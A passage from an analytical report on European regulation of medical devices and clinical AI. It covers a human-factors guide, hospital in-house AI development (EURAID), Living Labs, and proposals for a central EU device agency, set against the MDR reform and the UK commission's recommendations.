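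- Users make mistakes after the system changes or because it has several operating modes.

The team derived the list from usability and safety standards, regulatory guidelines and the scientific literature, and discussed it with experts in clinical practice, regulation and human factors. The seven recommendations apply before and after a product goes on sale. A maker should specify who will use the device, in what setting, and how tasks are divided between the human and the machine. Results should be easy to understand and fit the existing workflow. Staff may need training, and they need a safe alternative if the system fails. After launch, the maker should watch for misuse and over-reliance and tell users clearly when the system changes.

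Suppose a monitoring system wrongly warns that a patient's blood pressure is about to fall, and the doctor starts treatment without examining the patient. A conventional accuracy test would record one false alarm. Under the guide, the maker would also have to ask why the doctor acted on it. If the screen displayed the forecast as if it were a measurement, the maker should redesign the display. If the doctor had stopped checking because the system had been right all week, the remedy is training and a clear rule that the doctor confirms each warning. Or an update may have changed the alarm threshold and nobody told the ward. To find out which of these happens in practice, the maker would need data on how often staff act on false warnings.

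Experiments in other areas of medicine have shown this danger. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, describes a randomized experiment in which mammogram readers were shown computer-generated ratings, some of them deliberately wrong. Readers were right about 80% of the time when the rating was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and 45.5% among very experienced ones. Because this was a staged test with images, the figures cannot predict how often an intensive-care doctor would accept a false warning, but they suggest that experience alone offers limited protection.

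There is less evidence for deskilling. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another 2026 review, found that few of its included studies raised the problem and none had tracked it in a systematic, prospective way. The guide's seven risks are a reasonable checklist, but they are not equally well established. Its recommendations also still need pilot tests on actual devices, which TU Dresden describes as the next step, so nobody yet knows whether a maker who follows them will prevent more errors than one who follows the existing standards.

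### Hospitals that build their own AI

The guide is mainly for manufacturers and the people who evaluate their products, but hospitals may also build their own devices. Article 5(5) of the MDR lets health institutions make and use their own devices without a CE marking, provided they do not produce them on an industrial scale and no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. The institutions must still meet safety and quality-management requirements, and they remain liable for harm.

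*Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital "In-House" Medical Device Development and Implementation* (Schönfelder, Eberlein-Gonska and colleagues, 2026) sets out European Responsible AI Development (EURAID), a procedure for hospitals that develop their own medical devices. Its premise is that hospital AI often fails because developers design it far from the ward and consult staff too late.

One of the paper's examples is software that warns nurses about patients at risk of falls, pressure ulcers or malnutrition. A hospital that followed EURAID would first bring together its management, employee representatives and quality managers with a project team of clinicians, future users, developers, and data, IT and regulatory specialists. One person, the "AI-System Owner", would be accountable for the system's safety and performance. The hospital should tell each group how much influence it will have,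 because people who expect an equal say in everything may lose trust when they don't get it.

The second step is to agree on a goal and turn it into an intended purpose that names the problem and the target group. In the third step, the team builds the software, using the hospital's own data if it has suitable infrastructure and patient consent. The fourth step is testing, first on data not used in training and then, ideally, in a "silent" trial, in which the software runs alongside real care without affecting it. Under EURAID, safeguards should be stricter where an error would do more harm, so a tool that supports diagnosis needs stricter safeguards than one that schedules appointments.

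The fifth step is to train the nurses who use the software and the colleagues whose work it affects. Training should continue after launch, when over-reliance and deskilling may appear. In the last step, the hospital puts the system into service and monitors it for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients or medical practice change. It should also plan how to retire the system and secure its data.

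EURAID came out of individual consultations and four workshops. Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health initiated three of the workshops in 2024 and 2025, with 25, 24 and 17 participants. The Dresden center held the fourth, with five. EKFZ for Digital Health's *The EURAID Framework* lists university hospitals in Dresden, Hamburg, Aachen and Essen among the contributors, along with the federal health ministry, health and accident insurers, the trade union ver.di, a law firm and several research institutes. Schönfelder and Gilbert wrote the first draft, and the participants revised it over four months until they agreed.

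That is a broad group, especially for a paper on medical software, and the union's involvement adds some credibility to the sections on workload and job security. Patients had a smaller role. The organizers treated the participants as potential patients as well as experts, and two international patient organizations gave feedback. Many of the participating institutions are also listed as affiliations of the paper's 27 authors. Their agreement shows that people with different interests could accept the procedure, but it is not an independent test of it.

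The paper's examples don't supply one either. All three (the nursing tool, a program that drafts discharge letters, and a bedside voice assistant) come from SmartHospital.NRW, a research project in North Rhine-Westphalia that did not go as far as clinical testing. For the nursing tool, Schönfelder and colleagues suggest a trial comparing falls, pressure ulcers and malnutrition on wards with and without the software. None of the three examples lists employee representatives, quality managers or regulatory specialists among those involved, so the development teams also fell short of EURAID's own standard. Schönfelder and colleagues acknowledge that smaller hospitals may lack the staff for all these roles and that the legal duties may deter some hospitals entirely. The Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the MDR would simplify the rules for in-house systems.

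Scott Gottlieb, a former US FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, wants Congress to write a separate law for AI that academic medical centers develop and use themselves. He argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026 that such models should be regulated, but not as commercial devices, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Three experts RAPS interviewed supported the plan.

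Gottlieb and the EURAID team both think a hospital that builds a tool for its own patients differs from a company that sells one. Europe already has a legal category for such hospitals, and EURAID is voluntary advice on how to work within it, whereas Gottlieb wants to create such a category. His proposal covers only academic centers, while the European exemption is open to any health institution that meets the conditions. Large university hospitals are the most likely to have all the specialists EURAID calls for, so in practice the two approaches may apply to much the same hospitals.

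### Living Labs

A conventional clinical study works best with a fixed product, but developers of digital tools often want to change the product after seeing how patients use it. In *A roadmap for safe, regulation-compliant Living Labs*, Gilbert, Mathias and colleagues (2025) propose a supervised middle stage for testing unfinished devices, called a Living Lab. This is a test setting close to real care in which patients, clinicians and developers try out a technology together and improve it in rounds. Under the roadmap, the tests would depend on how mature the technology is, and developers would plan for likely changes in advance.

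The paper draws on the team's experience setting up a Living Lab for multiple sclerosis at Dresden University Hospital. Tjalf Ziemssen, who heads the hospital's Center of Clinical Neuroscience, is a co-author, and members of the university's ethics committee took part. In EKFZ for Digital Health's *Living Labs in Medicine*, Ziemssen describes the lab as an evolving concept that the team develops in continuous contact with the ethics committee and regulators. The paper also supports regulatory sandboxes for future health technologies, although the group's later article on AI agents gave them a smaller role.

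Multiple sclerosis, a chronic disease of the nervous system, suits this approach because patients need monitoring for years, much of it outside the clinic. A study protocol from July 2026, *MSPEECH (multiple sclerosis monitoring through speech interaction in clinic and at home)*, describes a plan to test whether recordings of patients' speech can help track the disease. The researchers plan three rounds with successive versions of the tool. In each round, they hold workshops or interviews, put the tool into real use and pass the feedback to the technology company ki:elements, which can revise the tool. They set limits on the changes beforehand and document them, so that the record could support an application for approval if the tool becomes a medical device.

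The safeguards matter because patients are using something that may not work yet. *Delivering high-quality multiple sclerosis care in Germany*, published in September 2026, lists continuous monitoring, written operating procedures and a dedicated quality and ethics function. It also calls for "dynamic consent", which generally means patients can revise their consent as the study changes. These measures take money and staff time, so a Living Lab is more realistic for a specialist center than for a small clinic.

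There is little outcome evidence so far, and MSPEECH is still only a plan. *AI-enabled Living Labs*, a review from March 2026, uses a similar voice task to propose measures of feasibility, data quality, usability and clinical usefulness, but says only that the model "may help" shorten the time before clinicians act. The Dresden lab shows that a hospital can set up a Living Lab. A stronger case would need a comparison of safety problems, time to approval and eventual use between tools that went through a Living Lab and similar tools that did not.

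### Four funded projects

The group's page on the EKFZ for Digital Health website lists four larger projects and briefly states the aim of each, but gives no funders, dates or results.

KIMEDS concerns using AI to help certify medical device software. If the AI worked reliably, it could save manufacturers and notified bodies time, but someone would first have to show that it does not overlook faults.

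CYMEDSEC deals with cybersecurity in Europe's digital healthcare systems, including connected medical devices. An attacker can make a device unsafe even if it performed well in clinical tests, so its security needs a separate assessment.

ASSESS-DHT aims to develop and harmonize methods for assessing digital health technologies across Europe. It addresses a problem that the intensive-care survey did not resolve. Hospitals can now find out whether a product is authorized, but they still have no common way to judge whether it is worth using.

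PATH is about "personal mastery" of health and wellness data, meaning people's control over information about their own health. Of the four, only PATH has a stated aim that centers on individuals and their data rather than on assessing or securing products.

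## How does the group want Europe to reorganize device regulation?

In October 2026, Schönfelder and colleagues proposed in *The Lancet Regional Health – Europe* that the EU create a central body to set strategy and guidance for all medical devices. It could be a new agency or a strong division of an existing one. Notified bodies would still approve individual products, even though the article's most worrying evidence is about how they make those approvals.

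### Many authorities, no one in charge

The notified bodies answer to authorities in 27 member states, and some countries, including Germany, delegate part of the work to their regions. National representatives write shared guidance in the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which the European Commission chairs. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) mainly coordinates drug regulation but also supports the expert panels for high-risk devices. None of these bodies is responsible for explaining the system's decisions on science and strategy or sharing them with the others. No public database records what notified bodies have decided, so two of them can reach different conclusions about very similar products, and neither conclusion sets a precedent.

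The article's example is an "artificial pancreas", which measures a patient's glucose and doses insulin automatically. The insulin falls under medicines law, the pump and sensor under device law, and the dosing algorithm under AI law. The expert panels may be able to advise the maker in advance on what evidence it needs, but the notified body makes the decision. Under the FDA's program for breakthrough devices, the same agency gives binding advice and authorizes the device.

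The evidence that this harms innovation comes mainly from a 2024 survey of 211 manufacturers of devices and laboratory tests. The article calls the survey representative and cites MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, as its source. It found that launches of innovative products in the EU had fallen by 33% among large device makers and 19% among small ones. Launches had fallen by 40% among large makers of laboratory tests and 12% among small ones. More than half of the small and medium-sized companies reported a decline in innovation, especially in developing new devices.

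MedTech Europe has an interest in these results, since its *MDR/IVDR revision* (2026) calls for a more streamlined system. The survey is still useful for showing where companies prefer to launch, but it cannot show that fragmentation is the reason. A company that avoids Europe because the MDR demands more clinical data might give the same answers as one that avoids it because notified bodies disagree, and an agency would mainly help the second.

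The safety evidence comes from CORE-MD, a research consortium that studied the evidence for high-risk devices. It looked for public clinical evidence from before the devices went on sale, and found some for 9% of the cardiovascular devices it analyzed and for none of the orthopedic implants. Doctors therefore had almost no way to weigh the risks and benefits for themselves. But a notified body may have seen confidential data, so the figures are evidence of secrecy and don't prove that the devices were untested.

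The expert panels' published opinions come closer to showing what notified bodies accept. In clinical evaluations that notified bodies had already accepted, the panels found poor study designs, samples that were too small and weak plans for collecting data after launch. All of these products still received approval. The panels see only certain high-risk devices, and approval alone does not show whether the maker first had to promise more data. The opinions are still the article's best evidence, because anyone can read them and see that serious objections did not stop an approval.

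### Who approves and who governs

"Centralization" can mean central approval of each product or central governance of the system, in which one body sets strategy, defines standards, oversees the notified bodies and is accountable for the results. Schönfelder and colleagues separate the two because nearly everyone in the European debate wants only central governance.

Between October 2024 and September 2025, manufacturers, national authorities, notified bodies, medical societies, members of the European Parliament, and a coalition of hospitals and patients all called for a central structure. They all wanted to keep the notified bodies. Doctors and patients stressed missing clinical evidence, while manufacturers wanted a single contact who could represent the sector. The article compares four possible structures.

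| Model | Power over strategy and guidance | Who approves products | Who prefers it | Cost, in the authors' judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency like the FDA | Full, including funding and policy | The agency | None of the groups | Large budget, but probably cheaper overall |
| New EU device agency | Strong and independent | Notified bodies | Manufacturers, national authorities | Needs a sufficient budget, but probably cheaper overall |
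| Division of an agency such as the EMA | Depends on its rank within the agency | Notified bodies | Medical societies, members of Parliament | Depends on its size and shared staff |
| Coordination office | Advice and shared decisions | Notified bodies | Notified bodies, hospitals and patients | Smallest budget, but duplication remains |

A coordination office only loosely matches what hospitals and patients asked for, which was a body that could give binding advice. Schönfelder and colleagues think such an office would be the easiest option to set up but too weak to help much. They favor the most centralized arrangement they believe EU law allows, either a new agency or a well-defined EMA division with strong powers.

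The group considers an FDA-style agency impossible under the EU treaties. The EU may act only where the treaties give it the power to, and in public health its action is meant to complement national policy. Under the 1958 *Meroni* case law, EU institutions also cannot give an agency open-ended policy choices. A later judgment on the EU's securities markets authority relaxed this limit somewhat, allowing delegation if objective criteria tightly define the agency's powers and there are strong safeguards.

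These limits rule out a single agency that controls funding, policy, enforcement and approval. They do not obviously rule out central approval of particular devices, since the EU already has a central procedure for many medicines. The obstacle to central approval is at least partly political. During the debates that led to the MDR, a parliamentary committee discussed central authorization for high-risk devices, and its members appeared split, according to Citeline's *EU Parliament’s Public Health Committee Debates Device Reform Proposal*.

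Under the group's preferred model, a company with a new kind of AI device could ask the central body what evidence to provide. The body would give binding, recorded advice and, if necessary, write a new classification rule. A notified body would then examine the product. The reasons for its decision would become policy for later cases, and an open database would show how existing devices are classified.

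The authors warn that approvals will remain unpredictable as long as individual notified bodies decide on highly innovative products. Their own model leaves those decisions with notified bodies, so it would solve the problem only if the central body could make them follow its advice. The authors call for a body that can define and enforce rules "as the US FDA does", but their comparison of the models leaves enforcement to the member states. Writing new classification rules might also test the *Meroni* limits, because it takes more policy judgment than applying existing criteria.

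### The case against an agency

Europe has rejected a central device agency before. Politicians and health insurers proposed one before the MDR, but industry, patient representatives and the European Economic and Social Committee opposed it, partly because of the cost. The EMA's budget for 2025 was 600.2 million euros, and industry fees covered 91.5% of it. Schönfelder and colleagues suggest replacing current charges with a similar fee model. They expect an agency to save money overall by reducing duplication, but they give no estimate. An agency that left approvals to notified bodies would need less money than one that approved products itself, but it would have fewer services to charge for.

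National governments would lose some control. Research on federal systems suggests that local decisions work better when regions want very different things from a policy. The authors reply that this hardly applies to the CE marking, because the marking is valid throughout the EU and the notified body need not be in the maker's country or the patient's. This is a good reply, since a patient in Spain already has no say over a notified body in the Netherlands.

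The FDA is a model for a European agency, but it also shows the risks of having one. It is part of the US executive branch, so its priorities change with each administration. The article lists recent concerns about rushed reviews, expert panels with financial conflicts, political interference in decisions on specific products, layoffs, and changes of leadership. Yet in their risk assessment, the authors rate it very unlikely that a European agency would become a single point of failure. The American experience is a reason to doubt that judgment. Keeping the notified bodies would offer some protection, because they could continue to assess products during a crisis at the agency.

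Schönfelder and colleagues concede that centralization is "neither a guarantee nor a precondition" of good regulation. Approvals could still be slow because the same patchwork of laws would apply.

The group had criticized that patchwork in January 2024, in a paper on AI that adapts cancer drugs and cell therapies to individual patients. Such treatments can combine products that fall under different laws. In TU Dresden's announcement, *Artificial intelligence in personalized cancer medicine* (2024), Gilbert called the rules "a de facto blocker to AI-based personalised medicine", but the announcement predicts only that they will make rapid clinical use difficult, and it names no treatment that they have stopped. The group wanted new ways to weigh the risks and benefits of highly personalized treatments, and more freedom to adapt digital tools already on the market. It also wanted the EU to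 adopt US solutions for some low-risk software that helps doctors make decisions. An agency could issue guidance on some of these proposals, but the rest would probably require legislation.

### Do the lessons from other sectors apply?

The article uses medicines, trademarks, food safety and banking to show what central bodies can achieve. One study it cites found that joining the EMA's central procedure reduced launch delays for medicines by 10.9 months. Protecting a trademark across the EU cost about 3,160 euros through separate national filings, while the EU trademark cost 1,975 euros at first and less than 600 euros later. In both cases, one application replaced many. Devices already need only one CE marking for the whole EU, so there is much less duplication to remove. Both examples also involve central approval, which the group does not propose.

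The European Food Safety Authority resembles the proposal more closely. The EU founded it in 2002 after the BSE ("mad cow disease") crisis. It assesses risks and gives scientific advice, and the authors credit it with helping improve public health, for example through salmonella control in poultry. They do not estimate how much of the improvement came from having a central authority. Success would also be harder to measure for devices because they are so varied.

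The nearest parallel to overseeing notified bodies is banking, where a public supervisor oversees private firms. A study of 745 European banks found that those under the EU's central supervisor reduced their exposure to credit risk, and another study linked central supervision to higher profits. But a bank can lose its own money if it takes too many risks, whereas a notified body earns fees from the manufacturers it assesses. Credit risk also shows up in regular accounts, while a flawed implant may take years to fail. The comparison supports consistent oversight of notified bodies, but it can't be used to predict how much safer patients would be.

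### Centers of excellence

The group's other proposal, which does not depend on a new regulator, is to create European Centers of Excellence in Regulatory Science and Innovation (CERSIs). Schönfelder, Gilbert and five co-authors called for them in a 2026 comment in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. Academics would lead the centers, which would develop evaluation methods, look out for new risks and train people, but would not replace regulators or make binding decisions. For example, a center might work out how to test generative AI in diagnostics before many such products reach notified bodies.

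The FDA set up CERSIs in the United States more than a decade ago, and the UK recently started its own program. Both bring regulators together with academics and industry, but in each country the centers have one main regulator to work with. The authors acknowledge that European centers would need clearly defined links to EU institutions, or their findings might never become official guidance. The October article therefore presents the European centers as a source of research for a central decision-maker.

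The EMA and the heads of the national medicines agencies already have a European platform for regulatory science research, which provides some of the groundwork. At one of its events, Commission official Dyląg noted the need for better methods of evaluating AI (*Regulatory science research*, 2025). The proposal is weak on evidence of results. In its announcement of the comment, EKFZ for Digital Health describes what the American and British centers do but reports no measured effect on safety or approval times. Gilbert's group would also be an obvious candidate to host a European center, so it could benefit from its own recommendation.

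### Reform in the EU and the UK

The Commission has chosen a more modest reform. On December 16, 2025, ten months before the group's article appeared, it proposed amendments to the MDR and the parallel regulation on laboratory tests. Trevino explains in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that the proposal would end fixed five-year recertification. It would also create adapted pathways for breakthrough devices and for orphan devices, which treat or diagnose rare conditions.

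The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, describes a system with the same basic structure, in which notified bodies keep their role and the MDCG remains the main governing body. The EMA would support coordination among national authorities, and the expert panels would advise more widely. Joint teams of national and outside experts would help monitor the notified bodies. Schönfelder and colleagues fear that such a mixture could combine the worst of centralized and decentralized systems.

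Member states broadly welcomed the proposal, but several wanted a clearer division of tasks between the EMA and the MDCG, which is close to the group's concern about accountability. The Commission evaluated the existing rules and estimated cost savings, but it did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing that the law's key features would not change. This fits the group's complaint, based on a 2025 paper that Melvin co-wrote, that no EU device law since 1990 has followed a scientific evaluation of the options and their effects on public health.

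The European Economic and Social Committee had once opposed a central agency. It supported the proposal in its *Targeted revision of the EU rules for medical devices* but warned against differences among notified bodies. The Commission has already taken a smaller step on this problem with an implementing regulation of May 4, 2026, which is meant to make conformity assessment more predictable and consistent, according to MedTech Europe's *MedTech Monthly* (2026).

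The main reform is not yet law. The Parliament's health committee adopted its position on December 3, 2026. Pharma Deutschland, an industry association, welcomed the position in *MDR-Reform*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organizations, warned that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some of its members are notified bodies and earn money from such checks. Parliament aims to vote in early 2027. In June the member states were still working toward a common position. Once they have one, they and Parliament must agree on a text.

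The revision could also change how the EU AI Act applies to devices. Negotiators agreed to amend the Act in May 2026, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence in medical devices*, and the European Parliament gave its approval in June, according to its *AI Act* (2026). The deal left medical technologies under the Act's high-risk requirements, although MedTech Europe had wanted them treated separately. The Commission's MDR proposal would limit how far the Act applies to medical devices. Several governments support this, but the TÜV-Verband objects to exemptions from the Act. The change could remove some overlapping requirements for the maker of an artificial pancreas, but medicines law and device law would both still apply.

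In the UK, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published its recommendations on September 10, 2026, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. It proposed staged authorization, in which a new AI model starts under close supervision and gains fuller authorization after performing safely in real use. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) also lists continuous monitoring, a public way to look up safety incidents, and stronger enforcement powers for the regulator. The government and the MHRA said they would respond formally later.

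Staged authorization resembles the Dresden group's 2025 suggestion that AI agents should gain autonomy in steps. Alastair Denniston, who chaired the UK Commission, also co-wrote the proposal for European centers of excellence. His role in both is not evidence that the group shaped the British recommendations.

There is also no evidence so far that EU legislators adopted the group's plans. The Commission made its proposal before the agency article appeared, and the Council's progress report mentions neither a device agency nor centers of excellence. Gilbert had an earlier way to reach policymakers through his work for the Commission. The adapted pathways and wider expert advice match some of what his group wanted, but national authorities and medical societies had also asked for special pathways and better advice before the proposal.
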